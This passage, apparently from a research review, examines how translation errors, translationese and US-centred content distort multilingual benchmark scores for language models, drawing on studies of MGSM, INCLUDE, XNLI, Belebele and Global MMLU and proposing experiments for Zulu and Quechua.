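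The method also biases the gains upward, because the team kept translating or rewording a problem until strong models could solve it. Some of the original translations may have been correct but hard to read, and simplifying those would raise scores without fixing an error. When the team had Gemini sort the changes by type, most were improvements in clarity, followed by corrections of wrong values. The corrected scores of 98% and above are therefore partly a product of the method, and the gains in the table are closer to an upper limit on the effect of translation errors than to an exact measurement.

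Peter and colleagues also point out that the method requires models that already do well on the task. In a language where most models perform very poorly, they would fail valid items as often as faulty ones, so their failures would not show which items to correct. The method worked in Swahili and Telugu but may not work in Quechua.

### Faulty items in tests that nobody translated

Correcting a test can raise scores even when the test was not translated. In *Test Set Quality in Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Kranti, Bernier-Colborne and colleagues (2025) examined the French and Telugu parts of INCLUDE, a benchmark of exam questions that its developers collected from the web in their original languages. Two native speakers per language read every item and marked those with problems. One Telugu item asked who won the "recent" Asian under-14 tennis championship, but the answer key was correct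 only for 2018.

In French, the most common faults were questions with several valid answers and questions that depended on one country's rules without naming the country. In Telugu, the main problem was English text, which affected 201 of the 548 items. Kranti and colleagues removed the faulty items instead of correcting them because some could not be repaired, such as questions about a missing picture. This left 327 of the 419 French items and 286 of the 548 Telugu items.

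All ten models scored higher on the reduced tests. GPT-4o rose from 79.2% to 88.4% in French, and Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model from Meta, rose from 49.8% to 59.3% in Telugu. Four of the small models gained less than one point in Telugu. They had scored between 27% and 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so faulty items could not have lowered their scores much.

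These gains are harder to interpret than those on MGSM, because nearly half of the Telugu test was removed and the remaining items may have been easier than the removed ones. When the team repeated the work on 500 Telugu questions from MILU, a collection of Indian exam questions, they kept 385 and found smaller effects, from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 4.4.

The comparison is still useful for judging translated benchmarks. Natively written items can also be wrong, incomplete or out of date, and these flaws can lower a model's score as much as mistranslations do.

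### Comparing items with and without errors

In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) looked for a statistical link between translation errors and wrong answers, without changing the items. They analyzed three of the DeepL-translated benchmarks in EU20: MMLU, the school science test ARC, and GSM8K, the math problems from which MGSM was drawn. Their sample had 651 translated items. Eight models answered most of them, which gave 4,993 answers, and the team also recorded whether each model had solved the English original.

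The models were right 73.0% of the time in English and 58.9% of the time in translation, a gap of 14.1 points. To find out how much of this gap came from translation errors, the team had four AI models mark the errors in each translation, then analyzed each model's marks separately. GPT-5.2 also marked faults in the English originals.

The analysis is a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how several factors together affect the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. Here the outcome is a correct answer, and the formula is:

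probability of a correct answer = σ(a·T + b·S + c·E + d)

T is 1 if the translation contains at least one marked error and 0 otherwise. S is the same for faults in the English original, and E is 1 if the model solved the English original. The term d adjusts for the language, the benchmark and the model, so that an easy benchmark or a strong model does not distort the result. The function σ converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The regression finds the values of a, b, c and d that best fit the 4,993 answers, and a measures how much a translation error matters when the other factors are equal.

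A translation error that GPT-5.2 marked multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.67. A model with a 70% chance of solving an item has odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.33. An error reduces these to about 1.56, which is a 61% chance. The same error reduces a 95% chance only to about 93%, so the effect is smaller on items that are easy for the model.

When GPT-5.2 marked the errors, a translation error lowered the chance of a correct answer by an average of 6.8 percentage points across all answers. The averages for the four AI annotators ranged from 5.6 to 7.5 points, which Thellmann and colleagues summarize as 6 to 8. As a check, they used xCOMET-XXL, a program that predicts where translation errors lie. It gave a smaller effect of 4.6 points, with a margin of error that just reached zero.

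A model may fail a translated item because the original was already too hard or confusing. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only items that the model had solved in English, and the effect of a translation error grew to between 6.1 and 10.7 points. Faults in the English text lowered scores by about 3.5 points, but this estimate is uncertain because few items had them. Leaving these faults out of the formula changed the effect of translation errors by about half a point at most, so they do not explain that effect.

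These averages combine very different errors. In a Danish math problem, 2 miles became 3 km, which changes the calculation. In an Estonian one, Santa's elves became ghosts or goblins, which doesn't affect the arithmetic. Each counts as one item with an error. It's likely that a few errors make the answer key wrong, so nearly every model loses the point, and that many others don't affect scores.

The result is also a correlation. Long, complicated items may contain more translation errors and also be harder to answer in any language, and accounting for whether a model solved the English version only partly corrects for this. On the other hand, the AI annotators often disagreed with professional translators about where the errors were, and such labeling mistakes usually make an effect look smaller than it is.

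### How much of the gap this explains

GPT-5.2 marked at least one error in the translations behind 63% of the answers. Multiplying this share by the 6.8-point drop gives a loss of about 4.3 points on the whole test, a little under a third of the 14.1-point gap. Thellmann and colleagues offer this only as an approximation. They also used the regression to predict each model's score with error-free translations. The predicted gains ranged from 1.1 to 4.6 points, depending on the annotator and the model. With GPT-5.2's marks, the gains were only 2.0 to 2.5 points, and the margin of error included zero.

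By either calculation, translation errors explain less than half of the gap. For comparison, Thellmann and colleagues cite Plaza and colleagues (2024), who attributed a 6% to 13% loss in GPT-4's accuracy on the Spanish version of MMLU to mistranslations. Spanish has a great deal of text and GPT-4 was a strong model, so GPT-4 made few errors, and mistranslated questions could have caused most of them.

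### Do errors change which model comes out ahead?

Thellmann and colleagues compared the observed ranking of the eight models with the ranking the regression predicted without translation errors. The two were almost identical, with a rank correlation above 0.999, where 1 means the same order. They conclude that errors lower all scores by a similar amount and rarely change the order.

The method partly assumes this conclusion. The formula uses a single value a for all eight models, so an error reduces every model's odds by the same factor. If one model were much worse than the others at guessing what a bad translation meant, the regression would average out the difference. Detecting it would require a separate value of a for each model.

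The MGSM results provide a check that doesn't need this assumption, because the team scored every model on both versions of the test. In French, the corrected questions raised the 11 models' scores by similar amounts, between 7.2 and 10.0 points. The effect of the new scoring program varied much more, because it depended on how each model wrote its numbers. On the original test, GPT-5 came tenth of the 11 models in French. The new program alone moved it to a tie for sixth, where it stayed after the team corrected the questions.

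Rankings can still change when models have similar scores. When Kranti and colleagues cut a Telugu test to 286 items, Llama 3.3 70B went from 4 points behind Gemma 3 27B to 1.8 points ahead. With so few items, each score is uncertain by about 3 points, so neither order is reliable.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) provides a stronger counterexample, from Greek. It trained several versions of a model on reasoning texts from a commercial model family, then used a model from the same family to translate math problems into Greek for testing. It kept 250 human-translated problems as a check. On these, the original model scored 95.6%, higher than the three versions with extra training. On the machine-translated problems, it scored only 90.7%, while two of the trained versions scored above 95%. According to the paper, this happened because the extra training had accustomed these versions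 to the translator's style of Greek. Translation therefore does not always lower all models' scores equally, and the risk of an uneven effect is greatest when the same model helps to produce both the training data and the test.

### What the European results leave open

All the languages in the regression are European, and a single commercial system translated the items. The loss on a whole test depends on how many items have errors and how much each error lowers the score. Neither figure is known for Quechua or Zulu, though machine translators probably make more errors in these languages than in European ones. The corrections to the Zulu sentences in FLORES can't provide these figures because they concern a different kind of translation.

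Each error could lower a score by more or by less, depending on how well the model reads the language. A model that reads Zulu poorly is less able to guess that "Thursday" should be "Tuesday", so it may lose points on errors that wouldn't stop GPT-5 from answering correctly. But a model that is already guessing loses almost nothing, as the small models in Telugu showed. If only one or two models can read Quechua well and the rest mostly guess, translation errors will lower the good models' scores and hardly affect the others, so a faulty Quechua test could make the best model look closer to the rest than it is.

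## Why do models often score higher on machine translations than on human ones?

Several recent comparisons have found that models score higher on machine translations than on professional human ones, even though translation errors lower scores and professionals should make fewer of them. How to interpret the scores depends on the reason. The machine-translated test is the fairer measure of a model's ability if the human translators made more errors, but it overstates the model's ability in the language if machine translations are merely easier for models to read.

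### The same items in three versions

The clearest evidence comes from *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 25 decision models on the same items in English, in a human translation and in a translation by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Decision models are language models fine-tuned to give a probability for each possible answer. Other software then acts on these probabilities, for example by blocking a request that is probably harmful.

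The team took 100 items from Belebele, the reading test, in 13 languages, and 100 from XNLI, which uses the same task as AmericasNLI, in 10 languages. Each XNLI item pairs two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and its label is entailment (the premise implies the hypothesis), contradiction or neutral.

The models scored higher on the GPT-6 Astra version in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language. The table gives the averages and results for some individual languages, in percent.

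| Benchmark and language | English | Human translation | GPT-6 Astra translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele, 13 languages | 98.8 | 94.1 | 97.7 |
| Belebele, Tamil | 98.8 | 83.5 | 92.6 |
| Belebele, Swahili | 98.8 | 95.0 | 98.1 |
| Belebele, German | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.0 |
| XNLI, 10 languages | 91.2 | 81.2 | 87.1 |
| XNLI, Hindi | 91.2 | 78.3 | 88.2 |
| XNLI, Swahili | 91.2 | 80.0 | 84.4 |
| XNLI, German | 91.2 | 87.8 | 88.2 |

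On XNLI, the models' average gap to English was 10.0 points with human translations and 4.1 points with machine translations, so a developer who used the machine version would report less than half the gap.

Twelve of the 23 differences were statistically significant, meaning too large to explain by the choice of 100 items, but neither of the two Swahili differences was. On XNLI, the Swahili gain was 4.4 points, with a margin of error from a loss of 2.1 to a gain of 10.4. Swahili was the only sub-Saharan African language in the experiment, so the evidence closest to Zulu is among the weakest.

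The higher scores do not prove that GPT-6 Astra translated better, because no native speaker reviewed its translations and nobody checked whether XNLI's inherited labels were still correct.

Du and colleagues suspect the same effect in tests of toxic language. On safety tasks, which include recognizing toxic text, the models scored 15 points lower in Swahili than in English but only 5 points lower in Tamil, even though they did slightly worse in Tamil than in Swahili across all tasks. The team attributes this reversal to people having translated the Swahili toxicity items, while GPT-6 Astra translated the Tamil ones. Accuracy on the Swahili items was 37 points below the English average, which was itself only about 57%.

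This comparison is weaker than the one in the table because it is between two different languages. Insults rarely have exact equivalents, so a human translator may choose a local expression that the models don't recognize, while a machine may choose a literal translation that they do recognize. The 37-point drop could also mean that some labels no longer fit the Swahili text.

### Errors in the human translations

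Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi (2024) argue in *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning* that many human translations in XNLI are faulty. They fine-tuned XLM-R, an older multilingual model, on English items and tested it on four versions of each test set. It scored 89.3% on the English originals.

| What the model read | French | Urdu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
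| Human translation | 83.5 | 74.0 | 72.7 |
| Google's translation | 85.3 | 81.8 | 77.3 |
| Human translation, which Google then translated into English | 83.7 | 73.6 | 71.9 |
| Google's translation, which Google then translated back into English | 86.6 | 84.8 | 83.6 |

In the last two rows the model reads English, so its weakness in Swahili or Urdu doesn't affect its score. Agrawal and colleagues find that the gap between the last row and the better of the two human rows is almost 11 points in Swahili and Urdu but only 2.9 in French.

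The 11-point figure probably overstates the difference, since Google's system can undo its own translation more easily than a person's. The gap is 4.6 points in Swahili and 7.8 in Urdu when the model reads those languages directly.

The strongest evidence for errors comes from human labeling, with no model involved. Agrawal and colleagues asked native speakers to label 200 items in each version without relying on the inherited label. The table shows how often their labels matched the original ones.

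| Language | Human translation | Google's translation |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 66.5% | 80% |
| Urdu | 60% | 71% |

On 200 English items, native speakers chose the original label 90.5% of the time. If the human translations were accurate but less literal than Google's, native speakers should have recovered the labels equally often from both. The differences of 13.5 and 11 points are larger than chance would normally produce with 200 items. But the labels are noisy, because the two annotators for each language often disagreed, especially in Urdu.

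Some of the translation errors are easy to see. One English premise describes "a pretty scary day", and the hypothesis, "It was a relaxing day", contradicts it. The Urdu translator took "pretty" to mean beautiful and left out "scary". A beautiful day may or may not be relaxing, so the correct answer became neutral, but the answer key still listed contradiction. In a Hindi item, "they were done speaking" became "they were speaking".

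XNLI may have so many of these errors because its translators worked on the premise and hypothesis separately and did not see the label. For MLQA, a reading benchmark, translators of each question could see the sentence that contained the answer. Agrawal and colleagues compared human and machine versions of the Hindi questions, both translated into English, and the model scored 78.4 on each.

Careful checking of human translations also appears to remove most of machine translation's advantage. The organizers of PISA, an international study of 15-year-olds, check its translations extensively. *mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) took 25 PISA questions in 43 languages and compared the official translations with Google Translate versions. Claude models averaged 92.3% on the official translations and 92.8% on Google's, while GPT-5.1 averaged 89.5% and 90.1%. A comparison across 198 languages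 also found little difference between human and machine translation.

The PISA comparison used only 25 questions, so it could have missed a moderate difference. The languages include Basque and Kazakh but none from sub-Saharan Africa and no Indigenous language of the Americas. The near-equal scores would be expected if errors caused most of the gap on XNLI, but strong models may also read both versions so well that easier wording makes no difference.

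Errors in the human translations could explain part of the gain on Belebele too. Its human-translated passages come from FLORES, in which reviewers corrected over a fifth of the Zulu devtest sentences. GPT-6 Astra retranslated the passages from English, so errors in the FLORES translations could not carry over into its version.

### Translationese and closeness to English

Even an accurate translation can be easier for a model than a native writer's text, because it can contain translationese, wording that keeps the patterns of the source language and that a native writer would not choose. The Quechua item about the bug in the cereal may contain an example. Both answer options begin with *payqa*, "she", just as the English options begin with "She poured" and "She lost". A Quechua verb already shows that the subject is someone other than the speaker or listener, so a native writer could have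 left the pronoun out.

Translationese may help a model that has learned mostly from English. If a Zulu sentence follows an English expression word for word, the model may connect it with that expression, even if a Zulu speaker finds the sentence strange. This would raise the model's score without making it any better at Zulu.

Machine translations seem to stay closer to English than human ones do. Agrawal and colleagues looked at attention, the weights a model gives to different words as it processes a text, and checked how often the high-weight words in English matched those in the translation. In Urdu, the overlap was 42.8% for machine translations and 37.5% for human ones, and in Swahili it was 42.2% and 39.6%. In French, the difference was only 1.7 points. These figures don't measure how similarity to English affects scores.

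Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, tried to measure that effect in Chinese. They divide the difference between two scores into two parts:

score on the translated test − score on a naturally written version of the same items = gain from English traces + loss from translation errors

Nobody has a naturally written version of the Chinese MMLU items, so researchers created a substitute. They had a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek rewrite 119 items in more natural Chinese while keeping their content. If traces of English had been helping the models, their scores should have fallen on the rewritten items.

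Scores rose slightly, by an average of 2.5 points across five models, with a margin of error from −1.7 to +7.1. On items that Lin and colleagues classified as having many traces of English, the gain was 10.3 points. But they had chosen these items because three OpenAI models all answered the English version correctly and at least one failed the Chinese, so scores had room to rise under almost any new wording. All three models had answered the items classified as having few traces correctly in both languages, so those models could only stay level or do worse. The average score on these items fell by 1.5 points.

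The two groups therefore provide little evidence about English traces. After a second human reviewer rejected more of the rewritten items, the overall gain shrank to 0.9 points, again with a margin that included zero. The rewriting experiment provides no evidence that English traces raise scores, but it has two limits. The Chinese items came from professional translators, who probably left fewer traces than a literal machine translation would. A language model wrote the "natural" version, so the experiment did not compare the translations with text by a Chinese writer.

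Another test in the same audit gave weak evidence in the other direction. Lin and colleagues machine-translated Chinese items from MMLU and Belebele back into English and gave three OpenAI models both the original English and the back-translation. The models scored 2.2 points higher on the original, with a margin of error from 0.1 to 4.4. The original wording may contain clues that translation into Chinese and back removes, but errors in the back-translation would also lower scores. Without the one model that often gave no readable answer, the difference fell to 1.5 points, with a margin that included zero.

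In *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) tested models on 2,490 items that native speakers had written in Spanish. Professional translators and a machine each translated the items into English. XLM-R scored 78.5% on the machine version and 77.5% on the human one, while RoBERTa, an English-only model, scored 79.0% and 78.7%. Both models scored slightly higher on the machine version even though there was no English original for it to resemble. XLM-R scored 81.0% on the Spanish originals, so translating the items into English, the language it was fine-tuned in, did not make them easier.

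### How a translator can hide repeated words

Artetxe and colleagues trace much of the difficulty of XNLI to something more specific than translationese. In English, a hypothesis that follows from the premise often repeats its words. Models learn this pattern and tend to choose entailment when the two sentences share many words. When someone translates the sentences separately, the same English word can become two different words, and the pattern weakens. This invented example shows how:

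| Version | Premise | Hypothesis | Hypothesis words found in the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | The doctor bought a car yesterday. | The doctor bought a car. | 5 of 5 |
| Spanish, translated together | El médico compró un coche ayer. | El médico compró un coche. | 5 of 5 |
| Spanish, translated separately | El médico compró un coche ayer. | El doctor adquirió un automóvil. | 2 of 5 |

All three versions have the same correct answer, entailment. A Spanish speaker knows that *coche* and *automóvil* both mean "car", so they can answer the last version as easily as the others. A model that relies on repeated words may choose neutral for that one.

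A third of the items in XNLI are entailments. After fine-tuning on English, XLM-R chose entailment for 32.4% of the English items but only 27.0% of the translated ones, where it chose neutral too often. When Artetxe and colleagues adjusted the model to give each answer equally often, its average accuracy rose from 81.0% to 82.4%.

They also fine-tuned the model on English items that had been machine-translated into Finnish and back, one sentence at a time. This gave the training data the same kind of mismatched wording as the test, and average accuracy rose to 83.2%. The change made no clear difference on the original Spanish items (80.8%, compared with 81.0%), so the benefit was specific to translated tests.

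This mechanism may explain part of GPT-6 Astra's advantage on XNLI. Du and colleagues had it translate all parts of an item together and told it to keep names and terms consistent. The human translators of XNLI could not do this. The mechanism is less likely to explain the gain on Belebele, whose human translators could see the passage and had to follow its wording.

A word repeated in English can take two different forms in Zulu, even when both translators choose the same verb. "Bought" in the premise would be *uthenge*, in the recent past, because of "yesterday". A translator who saw only the hypothesis could reasonably write *wathenga*, in the remote past. A model might still recognize the shared root, *-theng-*, but a Zulu reader could doubt whether the two sentences describe the same purchase.

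### Machine translations that lower scores

Models don't always score higher on machine translations. Across all the tasks that Du and colleagues compared with English, the models scored 4.1 points lower than in English on human translations, 5.3 points lower on machine translations made by the benchmarks' original developers, and only 0.6 points lower on GPT-6 Astra's translations. The tasks and languages differ between these groups, but the figures suggest that the quality of the translation system matters a great deal.

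In *XNLIeu*, Heredia, Etxaniz and colleagues (2024) machine-translated XNLI into Basque, then had professionals post-edit the result. Every model scored higher on the post-edited version. XLM-R, the best of the models trained only on English items, scored 81.1% on the post-edited version and 75.4% on the raw machine translation.

The raw machine translation contained errors that changed the answers. "No, I live off campus" became "I don't live off campus", and "I like feeling myself" became "I like the vessel myself". Post-editing usually keeps much of the machine's wording, so comparing the two versions mostly measures the effect of correcting errors. The result shows that closeness to English cannot make up for a weak translation system.

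Heredia and colleagues also had 621 items written natively in Basque, on which XLM-R scored only 73.8%. This doesn't necessarily mean that translated Basque is easier than native Basque, because the two sets differed in other ways. The team had told the writers to avoid clues that are common in English items, such as putting "no" or "never" in contradictions. The Basque word for "no" made up 1.61% of the words in the post-edited contradictions and 0.45% in the native ones. The native items also mentioned Basque culture more often.

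The drop may therefore come from missing clues or unfamiliar topics rather than from more natural wording. Three generative models, which were not fine-tuned on this task and so had not learned its clues, scored about the same on both sets. But they scored only around 50%, where guessing gives 33%.

Even among machine translations, better ones tend to raise scores a little. Yukhymenko and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compare one of their Ukrainian versions of MMLU with the one in Global MMLU. It preferred theirs for 8,750 of the 14,042 items and the older one for 2,016, though an automatic judge may favor wording that is easy for models. Models also scored slightly higher on their translations.

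In languages with fewer resources, people may still translate better than machines. *Labadain-MedQA* (2026) compared translations of medical texts into Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste. Healthcare professionals rated the human translations higher than a language model's for both medical accuracy and fluency, with overall averages of 4.43 and 4.02 out of 5. These ratings measure translation quality, not how models score on translated benchmarks, but they are a reason not to expect GPT-6 Astra's results in Hindi to hold in Quechua.

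### Why both explanations can be true

A gap between two average scores can have different causes in different items. In the Spanish example, the translator of the second sentence could also have written *la doctora*, because the English word "doctor" does not indicate gender. The hypothesis would then no longer follow from the premise, because it would describe a woman and the premise a man. Translating sentences separately can therefore make some items harder and leave others with incorrect labels.

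In Hindi, translation errors could explain the whole gap. Native speakers recovered the label 13.5 points less often from the human translations than from Google's, a larger difference than the 9.9-point gap between human translation and GPT-6 Astra in the 2026 experiment. This does not prove that errors caused all of it. XLM-R's gap in Hindi was only 4.9 points, so a model does not lose a point every time a reader would reject the label.

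The differences between languages do not settle the question either, because human translation errors and easier machine wording would both lead to larger gains in languages with fewer resources. German and Spanish gained less than one point from machine translation on both benchmarks. Human translators may have made fewer errors in these languages, or the models may handle them so well that easier wording cannot help much.

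### An experiment for Zulu and Quechua

To separate the explanations, an experiment has to correct the errors without changing the style, and then change the style without adding errors. For Zulu, the existing version of Belebele would be a good starting point:

1. Take 400 items in their human translation and have a machine translate the same English items, with the passage, question and options together. The system should not belong to the same family as the models under test.
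2. Ask Zulu speakers to answer both versions without seeing the English or knowing which version a person translated. Nobody should answer the same item twice.
3. Where their answer differs from the inherited label, have a bilingual reviewer find the error and correct it with as few changes as possible.
4. Have a Zulu writer rewrite the corrected machine version in natural Zulu, without changing its facts or removing repeated words.
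5. Score the same models on all five versions: the two originals, the two corrected ones and the natural one.

The pattern of scores would then point to a cause:

| Result | Most likely cause of the machine's advantage |
|---|---|
| Correction closes the gap between the human and machine versions | Errors in the human translation |
| A gap remains, and the natural version scores lower than the corrected machine version | Wording close to English |
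| A gap remains, and the natural version scores the same as the corrected machine version | Something else, such as more consistent use of words |

Several of these results could occur together, and the size of each change would show how much its cause contributes. The test needs many items because the expected differences are small. With 100 items, the Swahili gain on Belebele was 3.1 points, with a margin of error of about ±3.4 points. Using 400 items would roughly halve the margin, and using all 900 Belebele items would cut it to about a third. The models must also score far above chance in Zulu, or their scores will differ little between versions.

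Quechua needs a different starting point because Belebele does not include it and most translators work from Spanish. The Spanish items that Artetxe and colleagues collected would work. One group of translators could see the premise and hypothesis together while another saw only one sentence at a time, to directly measure the effect of translating them separately. A machine could translate the same items from Spanish, and the team would then look for wording close to Spanish instead of English. Reviewers would also have to convert all versions to one variety and spelling of Quechua before scoring.

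## Does a correct translation still test the same knowledge?

An accurate, natural Zulu translation of MMLU can still be a poor test of Zulu, because some items test knowledge of the United States. One accounting item is about the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), an American model law on trade. The correct answer is that a sale includes an implied warranty that the goods suit the buyer's purpose only if the seller knows the purpose and knows that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgment.

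A Zulu-speaking accountant in Durban could easily read a translated question about the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) and still get it wrong, since South Africa has its own law of sale. A model that learned American law from English texts might answer correctly despite weak Zulu by recognizing "UCC" and a few legal terms. The translation and the inherited label are both correct, but the score depends more on knowledge of American law than on Zulu. Replacing the UCC would require writing a new question, whereas XCOPA's translators could replace a faucet with a pipe and keep the rest.

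History items have the same problem. One pairs a Thomas Jefferson quotation with a question about what contributed to the drafting of the US Constitution. The answer involves the weaknesses of the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution. American high schools teach this, but a student in Lima or Johannesburg may never have heard of it.

An item that depends on local rules but doesn't name the country can do more harm, because its label may be wrong where the reader lives. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, distinguish four kinds of question:

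| Kind of question | The answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | Is the same everywhere | A law of physics |
| Region-conditional | Differs from place to place | A speed limit |
| Region-anchored | Concerns one region but is widely documented | A major historical event |
| Region-embedded | Concerns one region and appears mainly in local sources | A traditional musical instrument |

The Jefferson item is region-anchored, so its label stays correct in any language. A speed limit question written for American roads without saying so is region-conditional, and its label can become wrong when it is translated. Quechua speakers live in several countries, so even the language of the question does not determine which country's rules apply.

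### How much of MMLU depends on culture or region?

For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) asked 200 annotators to review 2,850 MMLU items in English, 50 from each of the benchmark's 57 subjects. The annotators marked whether a correct answer required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect, and at least three people reviewed each item. The team classified an item as culturally sensitive if half or more of its reviewers chose the same one of these tags, and as culturally agnostic, or neutral, if not.

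| Subject area | Items reviewed | Culturally sensitive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 650 | 442 | 68% |
| Other | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| Social sciences | 600 | 208 | 35% |
| Business | 200 | 36 | 18% |
| Medicine | 350 | 19 | 5% |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 950 | 23 | 2% |
| All | 2,850 | 792 | 28% |

The shares vary even more between individual subjects. The annotators found no sensitive items in clinical knowledge, computer security or econometrics. More than 80% of the items were sensitive in US history, philosophy, and government and politics. All of the moral scenarios items, which explicitly refer to moral standards in the US, were sensitive.

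Most of the sensitive items concern the West. Of those the annotators tagged with a single region, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. Of those they tagged with a single culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture, 1.3% Latin American and 1.1% African.

The 28% depends on a broad definition. The guidelines required annotators to count philosophical ideas such as David Hume's account of practical reason, logical fallacies, and units such as miles and gallons. Philosophy students in many countries read Hume, so some items counted as sensitive test knowledge that has spread far beyond its place of origin.

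A neutral item may still be more familiar in some countries than in others. Annotators judged only the English text, and the team applied their labels to the translations in 41 other languages. Schools in one country may teach a topic that schools in another leave out, even if the topic has nothing to do with either country's culture.

### Do culturally sensitive items change the rankings?

Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models in each language on all the annotated items, then separately on the sensitive and the neutral ones. On the neutral items, an average of 3.4 models per language changed rank compared with the full set, moving a combined 3.7 places. On the sensitive items, the averages were 5.7 models and 7.3 places.

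Part of this difference follows from the design. The neutral items make up 72% of the full set, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the full ranking. The sensitive items make up only 28%, and a ranking based on fewer items also varies more by chance.

The two groups also cover different subjects. Over half of the sensitive items come from the humanities, while 45% of the neutral ones come from science, technology and mathematics. A model that is good at history and weak at mathematics would rank higher on the sensitive items even if it were no better than other models on questions about American culture. Most models scored higher on the sensitive items, which Singh and colleagues attribute to this mix of subjects. But on a smaller version of the benchmark, with 200 sensitive and 200 neutral items per language, models generally did better on the neutral ones.

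Comparing sensitive and neutral items within one subject would separate culture from subject matter. Without that comparison, the results show that the choice of items affects the ranking, but not how much of the effect is cultural.

The effect was also weaker in low-resource languages, the group most relevant to Zulu and Quechua. In high-resource languages, an average of 6.8 models changed rank on the sensitive items and 3.3 on the neutral ones. In low-resource languages, which included Swahili and Shona, an average of 3.7 models changed rank on the sensitive items and 3.3 on the neutral ones. The total number of places moved still differed, at 7.9 on the sensitive items and 5.7 on the neutral ones. In these languages, a model's ability to read the question may affect its score more than its knowledge of American customs does. Neither Zulu nor Quechua was among the 42 languages.

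### Does a translated score predict a native one?

Developers often use translated MMLU when they lack a native test, such as a set of Swedish exam questions. In *Gold vs. Translation* (October 2026), Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, who also analyzed DeepL's translation errors, studied how well this works. They scored 29 models on DeepL translations of MMLU and on natively written tests in Estonian, Lithuanian, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian.

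Large models tend to do well on every test, so simply comparing the scores would be misleading. The team instead asked whether a model's score on translated MMLU helps predict its score on the Swedish exam once its size and Swedish reading ability are known.

They fitted two formulas to the scores of the 29 models:

- native score = a + b·log(size) + c·(reading score)
- native score = a + b·log(size) + c·(reading score) + d·(translated score)

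Size is the model's number of parameters (the values it learns in training), and the reading score is its result on Belebele in the same language. The fitted numbers a, b and c can differ between the two formulas. R² is the share of the variation in the models' native scores that a formula accounts for. If R² rises clearly when the translated score is added, that score contains information about native scores that size and reading ability do not.

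The table also gives Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.89 means the two tests put about 19 out of 20 pairs of models in the same order, and a τ of 0.51 means they do so for about three out of four.

| Native test | Language | τ | Rise in R² | Does the translated score help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov, entrance and licensing exams | Swedish | 0.89 | 0.128 | Yes |
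| INCLUDE, local exams | Lithuanian | 0.87 | 0.076 | Yes |
| NRK-Quiz, a broadcaster's quizzes | Norwegian | 0.85 | 0.041 | Yes |
| Exam-ET, school exams | Estonian | 0.88 | 0.024 | Yes |
| INCLUDE, local exams | Estonian | 0.72 | 0.059 | Uncertain |
| Citizenship and residence tests | Danish | 0.82 | 0.009 | Uncertain |
| SwedishFacts, people and events in Sweden | Swedish | 0.51 | 0.035 | Not detectably |

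A "yes" means the result held both when the team left out each of 17 model families in turn and when it resampled the models at random. The two uncertain results failed at least one of these checks.

The strongest results came from tests that share their subjects with MMLU. Skolprov contains 340 medical, dental and other health licensing questions and 125 on mathematics and physics. The rise in R² for the Estonian school exams looks small because model size and reading score already explained 95.4% of the differences between models. The translated score explained about half of the rest.

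For SwedishFacts, the rise was 0.035, which is larger than for the Estonian exams but statistically indistinguishable from zero because the other two factors explained much less here. The obvious explanation for their weakness is that MMLU contains little about Swedish people and events. But SwedishFacts is also the only one of the seven tests in which a model has to write the answer instead of choosing from a list. A model that recognizes a name among several options may not be able to produce it unaided, and the study cannot separate this effect from that of the local content.

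Translated MMLU scores can help predict results even on tests with local content. They helped to predict results on NRK-Quiz, although an AI model classified 86% of the quiz's items as culturally sensitive. This may be because models that have learned more facts about the world have also learned more about Norway.

Thellmann and colleagues repeated the analysis with each model's English MMLU score as an additional factor. The translated score still helped to predict six of the seven native scores, so it contains information that the English score does not. The exception was again SwedishFacts.

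All five languages are European, and DeepL translated all the items. For Quechua or Zulu, translation quality and the models' reading ability would probably affect both scores much more. The translated score might then predict the native score well simply because a model that can't read Quechua fails both tests.

### Which tests agree with people's preferences?

A benchmark can also be judged by whether it ranks models as users do. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, compared the rankings of 30 models on several benchmarks with their rankings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. These are the rank correlations for Chinese, where 1 again means the same order:

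| Benchmark | Origin | Correlation with votes |
|---|---|---|
| CMMLU, exam questions | Written in Chinese | 0.68 |
| Global MMLU | Translated by people | 0.49 |
| MMLU | Translated by machine | 0.47 |
| ARC, school science | Translated by machine | 0.82 |
| MGSM, word problems | Translated by people | 0.86 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that translation is not enough and that developers need local tests. The first three rows support this, because all three tests cover many academic subjects and the native one agrees best with the votes. But the two translated tests of science and mathematics agree with the votes even better, so a test's subject may matter more than its original language.

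The evidence for native tests is also narrow. The team tried one only in Chinese, and with 30 models each correlation could be off by 0.2 or more. The votes don't measure local knowledge either. The team examined user requests in six languages, and writing was the most common request in all of them. MMLU doesn't test what people judge when they prefer one model's letter or poem to another's.

### The defence of a common test

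These results support using translated items to test knowledge that schools teach in many countries. Almost all of the MMLU science and mathematics items that Singh and colleagues reviewed were neutral. A correct translation of a question about chemical bonds still tests chemistry, and a student in Cusco can learn the answer from a local textbook.

Neutral items also help separate language ability from knowledge. If a model solves an algebra problem in English but fails a faithful Zulu translation, missing facts about South Africa cannot be the reason.

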